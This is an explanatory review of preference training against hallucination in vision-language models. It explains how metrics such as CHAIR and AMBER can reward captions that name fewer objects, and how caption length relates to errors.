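# Faithfulness, detail and helpfulness in preference training against hallucination in vision-language models

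## How vision-language models are trained to hallucinate less

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about what is in front of a camera. The replies usually read well, but they can contain hallucinations, which are statements the image does not support, such as an object that isn't there, a wrong colour or a wrong count. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had people check responses to 146 prompts. The checkers found hallucinations in 61.0 percent of the responses from LLaVA 1.5, an openly available model from 2023, and in 45.9 percent of those from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from the same year.

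The standard way to reduce hallucination is preference training. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same image and prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model to favour responses like it. Models trained this way score much better on hallucination tests, but it is harder to establish whether this is because they make better use of the image or because they say less about it.

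### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far, and converts these scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same image and prompt should give the same caption almost every time. Lee (2026) notes in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* that the choice between nearly tied tokens can change when the computer processes a different number of images at once. The main alternative is sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities and so can produce a different caption on each run.

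A model ends a caption by generating a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which it can choose at any step instead of another word or word piece. There is usually also a hard limit on length, 512 new tokens in Lee's experiments, but the EOS token ordinarily ends the caption before that. A two-sentence caption and a six-sentence caption of the same photograph may differ only in the step at which the model chose the EOS token. Any training that shifts token probabilities can therefore change the length of captions, even if nobody intended it.

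Token-by-token writing also gives hallucination an easy way in, because each token depends on the preceding words as well as on the image. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, give a neat example. They took an image containing a knife and a plate, added visual noise to it, and looked at which word the model ranked highest after an opening that already mentioned the knife. At some noise levels "fork" became more probable than "plate", although the plate was the object in the picture. Their explanation is that the objects in question often occur together in the training data, so that habit fills in when the visual signal weakens. (With still more noise the top word became "pixel", which is at least honest.)

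Hallucination is only one way for a caption to fall short. Take an invented photograph in which a woman in a red coat walks a dog past a parked bicycle, and three invented captions for it:

- "A woman in a red coat walks a dog past a bicycle and a bench." There is no bench, so this caption contains a hallucinated object.
- "A woman in a red coat walks a dog." Every word is true, and the bicycle is missing.
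- "A woman in a red coat walks an animal past a bicycle." Also true, but "animal" is a vague word for something the photograph shows plainly.

A test that counts only false objects will flag the bench and pass the other two captions.

### Learning from pairs

Before preference training, a model such as LLaVA 1.5 goes through instruction tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers. Yu and colleagues point out that developers often generate these answers with a language model that works from text annotations of the image, which lets errors into the data. They also argue that imitation alone gives the model no negative examples, so it doesn't learn a clear boundary between supported and invented details.

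A preference pair consists of an image, a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, which serves as the negative example. In one pair from Yu and colleagues, the model had described a photograph of a clock tower with a clock face on each side, a time of 11:50, and orange and pink flags. A human annotator corrected only the wrong parts, changing the description to one clock face, on the front, a time of 15:26, and red, green, yellow and blue flags. The corrected text became the preferred response and the model's text the rejected one. The two responses are equally detailed because of how this pair was made, and pairs made in other ways may differ in detail.

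To turn pairs into a change in the model, most of this work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text-only language models. The older procedure first trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss, a number that training drives down. It rests on a comparison between the model in training and a fixed reference model. Let $s(y)$ be the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to a response $y$:

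$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss compares this value for the two responses in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w)-s(y_l))\big)\big]$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the input, here the image and the prompt together. $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser).
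- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it assigns to the whole response $y$. The logarithm of this probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training.
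- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training ties the model to the reference. A lower $\beta$ leaves it freer to move away.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To derive the formula, suppose each response has some reward $r(x,y)$, and we want a model that earns a high reward without drifting far from the reference. The best such model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on $x$ alone. Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the probability of preferring one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The extra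 term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This leaves $\beta\,(s(y_w)-s(y_l))$ inside $\sigma$, as in the loss, so no separate reward model is necessary.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so $s$ is 0 for both responses and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected response by 2. The difference is 3, so the logistic function receives 0.6 and the loss drops to about 0.44. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred response *fell* by 1 and that of the rejected response fell by 4, because the difference would still be 3. The DPO loss can therefore improve while both responses become less likely, and it doesn't determine which responses become more likely instead.

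The image enters the formula only as part of $x$, which is identical for both responses, and the formula contains no list of what is in the image. The model therefore has to learn everything about accuracy from the differences between preferred and rejected text, some of which may have nothing to do with accuracy.

### LLaVA-1.5-7B and five trained versions of it

Much of the direct evidence on preference training and coverage comes from one base model (the model before preference training), LLaVA-1.5-7B. Liu, Li and colleagues released it in October 2023 with *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. An image encoder called CLIP converts a 336-by-336-pixel picture into numerical features, a small two-layer network maps those features into the space in which the language model represents words, and Vicuna-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, writes the text.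 Liu and colleagues trained the system first on 558,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 instruction examples. All of the data were public, and even the larger 13B version took only about a day to train on eight GPUs. This small compute requirement probably explains why so many research groups built on it. LLaVA-1.5-7B is now old and small, so results on it may not hold for current systems.

Five preference-trained versions of it recur in the literature:

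- HA-DPO, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, rejects the model's own faulty description and prefers a version that GPT-4 corrected from the image's annotations, after rewriting both in one style.
- POVID, the method of Zhou and colleagues, prefers answers from the existing training data and rejects altered ones, some with errors that GPT-4V inserted and some that the model itself produced from a noisy image.
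- CSR, from Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, scores the model's own candidate responses by their probability and by how well they match the image according to CLIP, then sets the best against the worst and repeats the process over several rounds.
- RLAIF-V, from *RLAIF-V* (2024), builds its pairs from the feedback of open-source AI models.
- CHAIR-DPO, from Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, samples two answers and prefers the one with the smaller share of wrong objects, judged against the output of an object detector.

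As Lee observes, methods of this kind differ mainly in how they build the preference data, while their training objectives all follow the pattern of DPO. There are smaller differences in the training itself. HA-DPO adds an ordinary language-modelling loss to keep training stable, POVID adds a term for the noisy image, and CSR replaces its reference model after each round with the model it has just trained. Still, when two of these methods behave differently, the first place to look for the cause is their preference pairs.

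### Better grounding or fewer claims

The reported gains are large. *RLAIF-V* reports a relative reduction of 80.7 percent in LLaVA 1.5's object hallucination rate on one benchmark. But such a rate can fall for two reasons. Suppose a caption names six objects and one of them is not in the photograph. Training could bring the error rate to zero by making the model use the image better, so that it gets all six objects right, or by making it name only the three most obvious objects. Only the first change improves grounding, meaning that what the model writes depends more on what the image shows. As Lee points out, a model can make fewer claims without seeing the image any better.

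Published results give some reason to suspect that part of the drop in errors comes from describing fewer objects. Compagnoni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with several values of $\beta$ and tested it on AMBER, a benchmark of annotated images. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 7.6 to 3.0 percent, and the share of annotated objects that the descriptions covered fell from 51.7 to 46.6 percent. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5, which ties the model more tightly to the reference, raised both figures, to 3.8 and 48.7 percent. Compagnoni and colleagues regard this as a good balance, and it may be one, but the results do not show how much of the drop in errors would have come from the drop in coverage alone.

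This may be a minor matter for someone who can see the photograph, but blind and low-vision people often can't check a description against it. The participants interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) generally had no independent way to verify an AI description. They found it easiest to check descriptions of subjects they already knew, and one caught a wrong measurement only through background knowledge. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would not fully trust an AI system about medicine. When errors were less consequential, people in that study often blamed their own camera work rather than the model. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) notes that small errors are difficult to detect in a long description that is otherwise correct, and cites earlier work in which blind and low-vision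 users of object detection caught only about half of its errors.

False claims harm blind and low-vision users, so a model that makes fewer of them is valuable. But omissions are even harder to catch. If a caption leaves out a bicycle parked across the pavement, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and a person relying on the caption may walk into it. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) quote a user who asked for as much detail as possible about a street-view image. The study collected answers to 600 questions from blind and low-vision people, and found that they rated wrong answers as more plausible, and extraneous details as less relevant, than sighted evaluators did. These users therefore need true details that bear on their question, rather than simply more text.

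## How hallucination and coverage are scored

CHAIR and AMBER, the two most common hallucination tests of free descriptions, both compare the objects a caption names with a list of what is in the image. A test's formula determines whether it can also register an object the caption leaves out, such as a bicycle.

### CHAIR and object recall

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It works on photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined and labelled objects of 80 kinds. The scoring program processes each caption in four steps:

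1. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It looks each word up in a synonym table that maps words to the 80 object categories. "Player", for instance, counts as a person.
3. It treats some two-word compounds as units, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
4. It marks every object mention that has no counterpart in the image as hallucinated.

The list of objects in an image combines the annotators' labels with the objects that people named in reference captions of the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that either source alone produced error rates that were too high. COCO labels dining tables, for example, but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call "table" in captions.

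The program then computes two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One model in the 2018 study captioned a photograph with no bench "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." One of the three objects in the caption is wrong, so its CHAIRi is 0.33 and it counts as a faulty caption in CHAIRs.

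Neither formula has a term for objects that the caption omits. Rohrbach and colleagues justified this by arguing that captions are summaries and by citing earlier work in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. The captions in their study were also short, averaging about nine words. They presented CHAIR as a complement to older scores that compare a caption with human-written ones. Adding one minus CHAIRs to one of those scores, CIDEr, raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. They also recommended that researchers examine metrics for missed objects. CHAIR has since become a headline score for much longer texts, such as the LLaVA-1.5-7B captions in Lee's experiments, which average about 90 words.

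The missing term is easy to add. Object recall is the share of annotated objects that the captions mention:

$$\text{Recall}=\frac{\text{annotated objects that the captions mention}}{\text{all annotated objects}}$$

*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIRi and CHAIRs to check that a method doesn't reduce hallucination by dropping content.

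### AMBER

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was designed to measure coverage. It has 1,004 images annotated for 337 kinds of object, including background objects such as floors and carpets. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." and a program extracts the nouns from its reply. The program keeps only nouns that occur somewhere in AMBER's annotations, which removes words such as "picture" and "distance".

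Let $R$ be the remaining nouns, $A$ the annotated objects in the image, and $H$ a list of absent objects that annotators thought a model might imagine in this scene. The vertical bars stand for the number of items. Each description then gets four scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|}\qquad \text{Cover}=\frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|}\qquad \text{Cog}=\frac{|R\cap H|}{|R|}$$

$$\text{Hal}=1\ \text{if CHAIR}>0,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0$$

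Suppose the annotators of the photograph with the red coat had listed a woman, a coat, a dog, a bicycle and a pavement as present, and a bench as an absent object that models are likely to mention. A description that names the woman, the coat, the dog and a bench scores 0.25 on CHAIR, 0.6 on Cover, 1 on Hal and 0.25 on Cog.

The formula for Hal contains only object nouns, although *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) describes Hal as also covering errors in attributes and relations. AMBER tests attributes and relations through separate yes/no questions.

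Scores with the same name are not interchangeable either. Compagnoni and colleagues explain that AMBER computes each score per description and then averages, while the COCO version of CHAIR pools all mentions before dividing. If one caption has 1 wrong mention out of 10 and another has 1 out of 2, pooling gives 2 out of 12, or 17 percent, while averaging gives 30 percent. The object lists differ too. LLaVA-1.5-7B reaches a recall of 80.5 percent on Lee's 500 COCO images but a Cover of 51.8 percent on AMBER, probably in large part because AMBER's annotators listed many more objects.

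### What an object list misses

A caption's CHAIR score stays the same if it gives the woman a blue coat instead of a red one, or puts her behind the bicycle instead of in front of it. An invented lamp post doesn't change the score either, because lamp posts are not among the 80 COCO categories. The synonym table also hides some errors. It counts "player" as a person, so a caption can call a spectator a player without penalty. AMBER's longer list catches more invented objects, but its noun extraction makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that the software may mistake the colour "orange" for a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object.

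CHAIR also fails to penalize vague words. Rohrbach and colleagues blocked a captioning model from using words for COCO objects that were not in the image. The model had originally described one photograph as a cat lying on the ground with a frisbee. The photograph did contain a frisbee, but the animal was not a cat. With "cat" blocked, the caption became "A black and white animal laying on the ground." Its CHAIR score improves because it contains no hallucinated object, even though it omits the frisbee and "animal" is very vague. Detecting such vagueness requires other measures that compare how specific the words are.

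How much CHAIR misses in practice is less certain. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) re-annotated 20 COCO images and checked how many of the truly hallucinated objects CHAIR identified, with a deduction for false alarms. CHAIR scored 30 percent on captions from LLaVA-1.5 and about 6 percent on those from GPT-4V, whose wording is more varied. The paper's own method scored 90 and 82 percent, respectively. Twenty images are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a fixed word list works badly for models with a large vocabulary.

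### Why leaving things out pays

CHAIRs and Hal measure whether a caption contains any error, which puts captions that name more objects at a disadvantage. Suppose each object that a model names is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A caption with 3 objects is then error-free with probability $0.9^3$, or 73 percent, and a caption with 8 objects with probability $0.9^8$, or 43 percent, even though the model is equally reliable about each object.

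Real errors are not independent. Rohrbach and colleagues observed that one hallucinated object may lead to another, so errors probably cluster in some captions, leaving more captions error-free than this calculation predicts. Even so, naming more objects can raise the share of captions with an error but can't lower it, because an added object doesn't remove an existing error.

AMBER results show the same pattern. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than CogVLM, an open model (4.6 against 5.6 percent), and covered more objects (67.1 against 57.2 percent), but its Hal was worse (30.7 against 23.6 percent). Newer models show this more strongly. *SAVAA* (2026) reports a CHAIR of 7.7 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, almost the same as the 7.8 percent that Wang and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5. Qwen3-VL-8B covers 73.6 percent of the annotated objects, against 51.0 percent for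 LLaVA-1.5, but its Hal is 59.2 percent against 36.4. This comparison is rough because the two studies may differ in their settings. Even so, ranking the two models by Hal alone would put LLaVA-1.5 well ahead, although its CHAIR is no better.

The share of mentioned objects that are wrong, as in CHAIRi, has no such built-in penalty for length, but a model can still lower it by saying less. For example, a photograph might contain 5 objects and have two captions, neither of which mentions an object more than once.

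| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong objects | 2 | 0 |
| Error rate | 33% | 0% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of named objects that are correct) and recall. With $c$ correct objects, $n$ named objects and $t$ true objects, it simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{n+t}$$

which is 8/11 for caption A and 6/8 for caption B. The error rate drops from a third to nothing, while F1 hardly moves.

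The two scores also favor different decisions about a doubtful object. Naming one more object lowers the expected error rate only if its chance of being wrong is below the caption's current error rate. If that rate is 10 percent, a model trying to lower it should leave out an object it is 85 percent sure of. Naming the object raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. F1 is at most 1, so naming any object that is more likely present than absent raises expected F1.

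F1 isn't the right score for every purpose, because it fixes the relative weight of invented and missing objects. A blind pedestrian might choose a very different weighting, depending on whether the object is a bench or a bicycle across the path. But training a model only on the error rate rewards it for leaving out objects it has probably recognised correctly.

### Counting each object once

Long captions mention the same objects repeatedly, and CHAIRi counts every mention. If a caption mentions a woman four times, a dog four times and a nonexistent bench once, its CHAIRi is 1/9, or 11 percent, although one of its three objects is invented. One more mention of the dog would lower CHAIRi to 10 percent.

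Lee therefore also reports a distinct-object hallucination rate, which counts each object once per caption and would be 33 percent here. The choice matters because 57 to 65 percent of the object mentions in his COCO captions, and 49 to 54 percent on AMBER, repeat a category that the caption has already named. Some papers obscure the difference by writing the formulas with sets, which contain each object only once, as *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) does for AMBER. In Lee's AMBER scores, which match those of the official program, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CHAIR of 7.5 percent but a distinct-object rate of 12.0 percent. Part of that gap may come from averaging, because Lee pools the distinct objects over all captions.

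Lee combines the precision of distinct objects with recall into a set-level F1, so that both halves of the score count each object once. These are his results, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5-7B and four preference-trained versions of it on 500 COCO images:

| Model | CHAIRi | Distinct-object rate | Recall | Set-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 26.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
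| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 7.3 | 65.1 | 76.5 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 11.4 | 66.0 | 75.7 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 21.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 |

The base model's distinct-object rate is almost twice its CHAIRi, which implies that captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Counting each object once can also change a ranking. RLAIF-V scores better than CHAIR-DPO on CHAIRi but 0.1 points worse on the distinct-object rate, a gap too small to justify preferring CHAIR-DPO.

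The last column is close to the worked example. All four trained models make somewhat or far fewer errors but also name fewer of the true objects, and F1 barely changes. The largest change in F1 is RLAIF-V's gain of 1.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 4.0. On a second set of 500 images, no model gained significantly either, and CSR lost 2.0 points, with an interval from −3.9 to −0.2. These results leave open whether the models use the image better, but they show that a large drop in CHAIRi is weak evidence about the overall quality of the object list.

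### When papers leave coverage out

AMBER provides Cover, but papers can omit it. *PruneHal* (2025) reports only CHAIR, Hal and Cog, on the grounds that these are the three scores that concern hallucination. AMBER's own summary score, the AMBER Score, also leaves out Cover. It is the average of one minus CHAIR and an F1 from the yes/no questions. In *SAVAA*, a method that changes how LLaVA-NeXT-7B attends to the image raised this score from 90.4 to 90.8. CHAIR improved from 7.8 to 7.0 percent, but Cover dropped from 63.9 to 61.2 percent and the yes/no F1 fell slightly.

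Reporting Cover can change how a method is judged. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to reduce hallucination during generation without further training. Compared with the same search procedure alone, DeCo lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal from 35.5 to 27.6 percent, but it also lowered Cover from 49.7 to 46.4 percent. Their own method cut CHAIR from 6.9 to 2.8 percent while Cover barely changed, from 51.0 to 51.2 percent, which shows that reducing hallucination need not reduce coverage. On COCO, however, the paper reports only CHAIRi and CHAIRs, so readers cannot check whether coverage held up there too.

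A model can lower its hallucination score by naming fewer objects, so *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* always reports a hallucination score with a coverage score, pairing CHAIRs with recall on COCO and Hal with Cover on AMBER. Some other evaluations compare captions of equal length instead, but a caption can name fewer objects without getting shorter. In Lee's tests, for example, RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than its base model.

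### Language models as judges

A language model can replace the fixed word list and recognise descriptions that no synonym table contains. VALOR-Eval, by Qiu and colleagues, uses GPT-4 in this way. Its benchmark has 211 images with human annotations of objects, colours, counts, positions and relative sizes. Qiu and colleagues chose many of the images to mislead models, by looking for scenes with only one half of a familiar pair.

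GPT-4 first extracts the relevant features from a model's description, then matches them against the annotations. It sorts the matches into two groups. "Plaid shirt" matches "checkered shirt" directly, while "red clothes" is only a broader match for "red dress". With $F_R$ for the features in the description, $F_G$ for the annotated ones, $D_M$ for direct matches and $D_B$ for broader ones, the scores are

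$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{|D_M\cup D_B|}{|F_R|}\qquad \text{Coverage}=\frac{|D_M|}{|F_G|}$$

A broader word counts as faithful but adds nothing to coverage. Replacing "dog" with "animal" therefore lowers a caption's coverage but not its faithfulness. CHAIR can't measure this loss of detail.

In their results, Emu2, an open model, was the most faithful of the ten models and the least informative, averaging 75.0 percent on faithfulness and 8.1 percent on coverage. GPT-4V averaged 54.6 percent on faithfulness and 28.0 percent on coverage. A ranking by faithfulness alone would put Emu2 first, although its descriptions contained less than a tenth of the annotated features.

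On descriptions from one model, InstructBLIP, the automatic scores correlated well with human scores, from 0.78 for the faithfulness of positions to 0.99 for the faithfulness of object attributes. Qiu and colleagues did not repeat this check for the other models, and they warn that biases in GPT-4 will probably affect the results. GPT-4 compares two texts and doesn't look at the image, so VALOR-Eval counts a correct detail against faithfulness if the annotators left it out. CHAIR would ignore such a detail if the object were not among its 80 categories.

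MMHal-Bench tests a model's answers to questions about images instead of its descriptions of them. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, built it from 96 image-question pairs covering eight question types and 12 groups of COCO objects. They wanted open questions because a model's answers to yes/no questions, as in the POPE benchmark, sometimes contradict its own detailed descriptions. Evaluation focuses on whether an answer contains a hallucination, and they report good agreement with human evaluations. With only 96 questions, a single answer shifts a percentage by about one point. They also selected the questions adversarially against one early LLaVA model, so the benchmark may be less informative about models that fail in other ways.

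With open-ended answers, a judge must also decide what counts as a hallucination. In one example from Sun and colleagues, models are asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but nobody is riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. Their preference-trained model replied that the image did not give enough information, noted that the motorcycle was parked, and added that the rider could be a man or a woman. Sun and colleagues present this as the less hallucinated answer, and it is, but it still refers to a rider who doesn't exist. They also note that automated evaluation with language models may favour longer answers, and that longer answers from vision-language models tend to contain more hallucinations.

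## Why longer descriptions contain more errors

Longer descriptions contain more hallucinations, partly because they mention more objects and partly because a larger share of those mentions are wrong. A model that learns to stop earlier will therefore score better on hallucination tests, even if it recognises objects no better than before.

### How errors rise with length

The most systematic measurements come from Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*. They had 12 models describe the same 256 COCO images in response to 25 prompts. Some prompts asked for one sentence, others for "an elaborate and comprehensive analysis". For each model and prompt, they measured the average caption length and the CHAIR score.

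An early LLaVA model wrote 19 words on average when asked for one sentence and 112 when asked for an elaborate analysis. Its CHAIRs rose from 14.8 to 37.9 percent and its CHAIRi from 7.4 to 12.0 percent. Across the 25 prompts, length correlated with CHAIRs at 0.91 or higher for every model tested, and with CHAIRi at 0.75 to 0.99.

CHAIRs should rise somewhat whenever captions name more objects. The rise in CHAIRi is more informative because it means that the added mentions are more often wrong than the earlier ones. For InstructBLIP, a straight line fitted to the 25 points gives a CHAIRi of 2.4 percent for 20-word captions and 10.6 percent for 80-word captions. If the long captions mention objects at a steady rate and are as reliable over their first 20 words as the short captions, about 13 percent of the mentions after the 20th word must be wrong.

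Most prompts that produce long captions also ask for detail, so the wording might cause the errors directly. InstructBLIP provides a partial check, because its captions often didn't match the length the prompt suggested. When asked for "a thorough account", it wrote only 12 words on average, and 2 percent of those captions contained a hallucinated object. When asked for one sentence, it wrote 44 words, and 15 percent did. This fits the conclusion of Wei and colleagues that prompts affect hallucination mainly through length, but it doesn't explain why the later part of a caption is less reliable.

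### Training captions that are too detailed

One explanation, from Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) in *Less is More*, is that the long, detailed captions used to train LLaVA mention things the vision-language model cannot make out, such as small or easily confused objects. A model trained to match their length and detail learns to keep writing after it has run out of objects it can recognise. In line with this, they found that an early LLaVA model gave less probability to the EOS token at the true end of a caption as instruction tuning went on.

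Their remedy depends on the model having some usable signal of when a caption is complete. To look for one, they fed existing captions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, measured the probability of the EOS token after each sentence, and changed one part of the input at a time:

- They added noise to the image, which left less to recognise. The EOS token became more probable.
- They placed a second, random image next to the original, which added content that the caption didn't describe. The EOS token became less probable. Replacing the original image with a random one had a similar effect.
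- They hid the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model, so that less of the image seemed to have a description. The EOS token became less probable.

The number of words before each stopping point was the same throughout, so a habit of stopping after a certain length can't explain these shifts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the model compares its text with the image and tends to stop when the text covers what it perceives. The tests show that stopping depends on the image, but not that the model would stop just before the objects it is likely to get wrong.

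The proposed fix is a small change to the instruction-tuning loss. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the next token in the training caption and

$$p_y=\frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}}\exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's score for token $j$, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. Raising the probability of $y$ lowers that of every other token, including the EOS token. Each time a long training caption continues past a point where the model might have stopped, training makes the model less likely to stop there.

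Selective EOS supervision, as they call their method, leaves the EOS token out of the sum wherever the training caption continues:

$$p_y^{*}=\frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}\setminus\{\text{EOS}\}}\exp(z_j)}$$

At the end of the caption, the ordinary formula applies. Suppose the training caption continues after some sentence with the word "The", and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.3 and the EOS token a probability of 0.5. The ordinary loss is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20, and reducing it pushes the EOS score down. Under the modified loss, the probability of "The" is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The loss is then 0.51, and reducing it does not push the EOS score up or down.

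The modified loss thus raises the EOS score at the ends of captions and never directly lowers it elsewhere. This alone should make captions shorter, whether or not the stopping point is related to the limits of the model's vision.

Training for one pass over 23,000 detailed captions gave these results on 500 COCO images (all but the word counts in percent):

| Model | Words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
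|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.6 → 79.7 | 50.0 → 40.2 | 15.4 → 12.3 | 77.1 → 75.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4 → 27.0 | 13.8 → 13.2 | 64.8 → 57.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0 → 27.0 | 11.1 → 9.8 | 66.3 → 66.6 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions became a fifth shorter but recall fell by only 1.4 points, so the last part of its captions had added few real objects. The older LLaVA-7B's recall fell by 7.7 points while its CHAIRi barely changed, which suggests that it mostly just named fewer objects. Each result comes from a single training run.

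Cutting captions short also reduces hallucination, so Yue and colleagues compared their method, selective EOS supervision, with two cruder ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One kept only the first part of each caption, and the other adjusted the EOS score during generation. Both reduced hallucination but also lowered recall, and at every setting they either removed fewer errors or lost more recall than selective EOS supervision did. One plausible reason is that truncation removes the same share of every caption, while a trained model can stop early on a simple image and continue on a crowded one.

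Of the objects that the original model named and the trained model left out, 72 percent were hallucinations, compared with about 27 percent of all objects in the original captions. Training therefore removed hallucinated objects disproportionately, although any method that cuts the less reliable end of a caption would do this to some extent. The model showed little sign of recognising objects better, as its accuracy on POPE's questions about whether an object is present was 86.9 percent before training and 86.8 percent after. Yue and colleagues describe late stopping as only the simplest of several causes of hallucination.

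A second experiment suggests that the effect of training captions on when a model stops matters more than their average length. Each training example was scored by how strongly it would push the EOS probability up at its end and down before that, and the older LLaVA-7B was retrained without the worst 20 percent. Its captions shrank from 58 to 46 words, and CHAIRs fell from 35.4 to 27.0 percent. Removing the best 20 percent instead lengthened captions to 101 words and raised CHAIRs to 46.6 percent. The captions were more than twice as long in the second case as in the first, yet the training examples differed little in average length, at 168 words in one case and 177 in the other.

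### Length or context

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that length itself is mostly not the cause. To test the common view that errors accumulate with each added token, they changed the context and recorded where hallucinated objects appeared, as a fraction of the response's length. If that view is right, hallucinations should stay concentrated late in the response when the context changes.

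In one test, the researchers cropped each image to a central square with about a third of its area. In the other, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked the model for further details. They used only 50 images because the cropped ones had to be annotated again by hand. Hallucinations appeared earlier in both tests. In a follow-up, they included zero, one or two descriptive sentences in the prompt, and added padding so that every prompt had the same number of sentences. The more description the prompt contained, the earlier the hallucinations appeared.

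They attribute this to two pressures from the context. The model has to stay consistent with its earlier text without repeating it, and it has to produce an answer that seems complete. Once it has mentioned the objects it recognises, it adds others that would fit the scene. They also gave models five different prompts for each image and found that hallucinated objects tended to recur. On average, only about 30 percent of these objects appeared in just one of the five responses. This is evidence against errors building up at random, because random errors should differ more between responses.

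A simpler possible explanation for the position test results is that models name obvious objects first and doubtful ones later. Two sentences of description already cover some of the obvious objects, and a crop leaves fewer of them in the picture, so in both cases the model reaches the doubtful ones sooner. Hallucinations would then appear earlier even if the preceding text did not itself encourage them. Under either explanation, the errors begin when the model keeps writing after it has named what it recognises, as Yue and colleagues also propose. The position tests make it less likely that word count itself is the cause.

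Wei and colleagues found that hallucinations were more common in captions with phrases that extend a list, such as "in addition", "including" and "also". When they blocked these phrases, the average CHAIRs across ten models fell from 29.1 to 26.6 percent at a caption length of 60 words. The drop is small, so these phrases can explain only a minor part of the problem.

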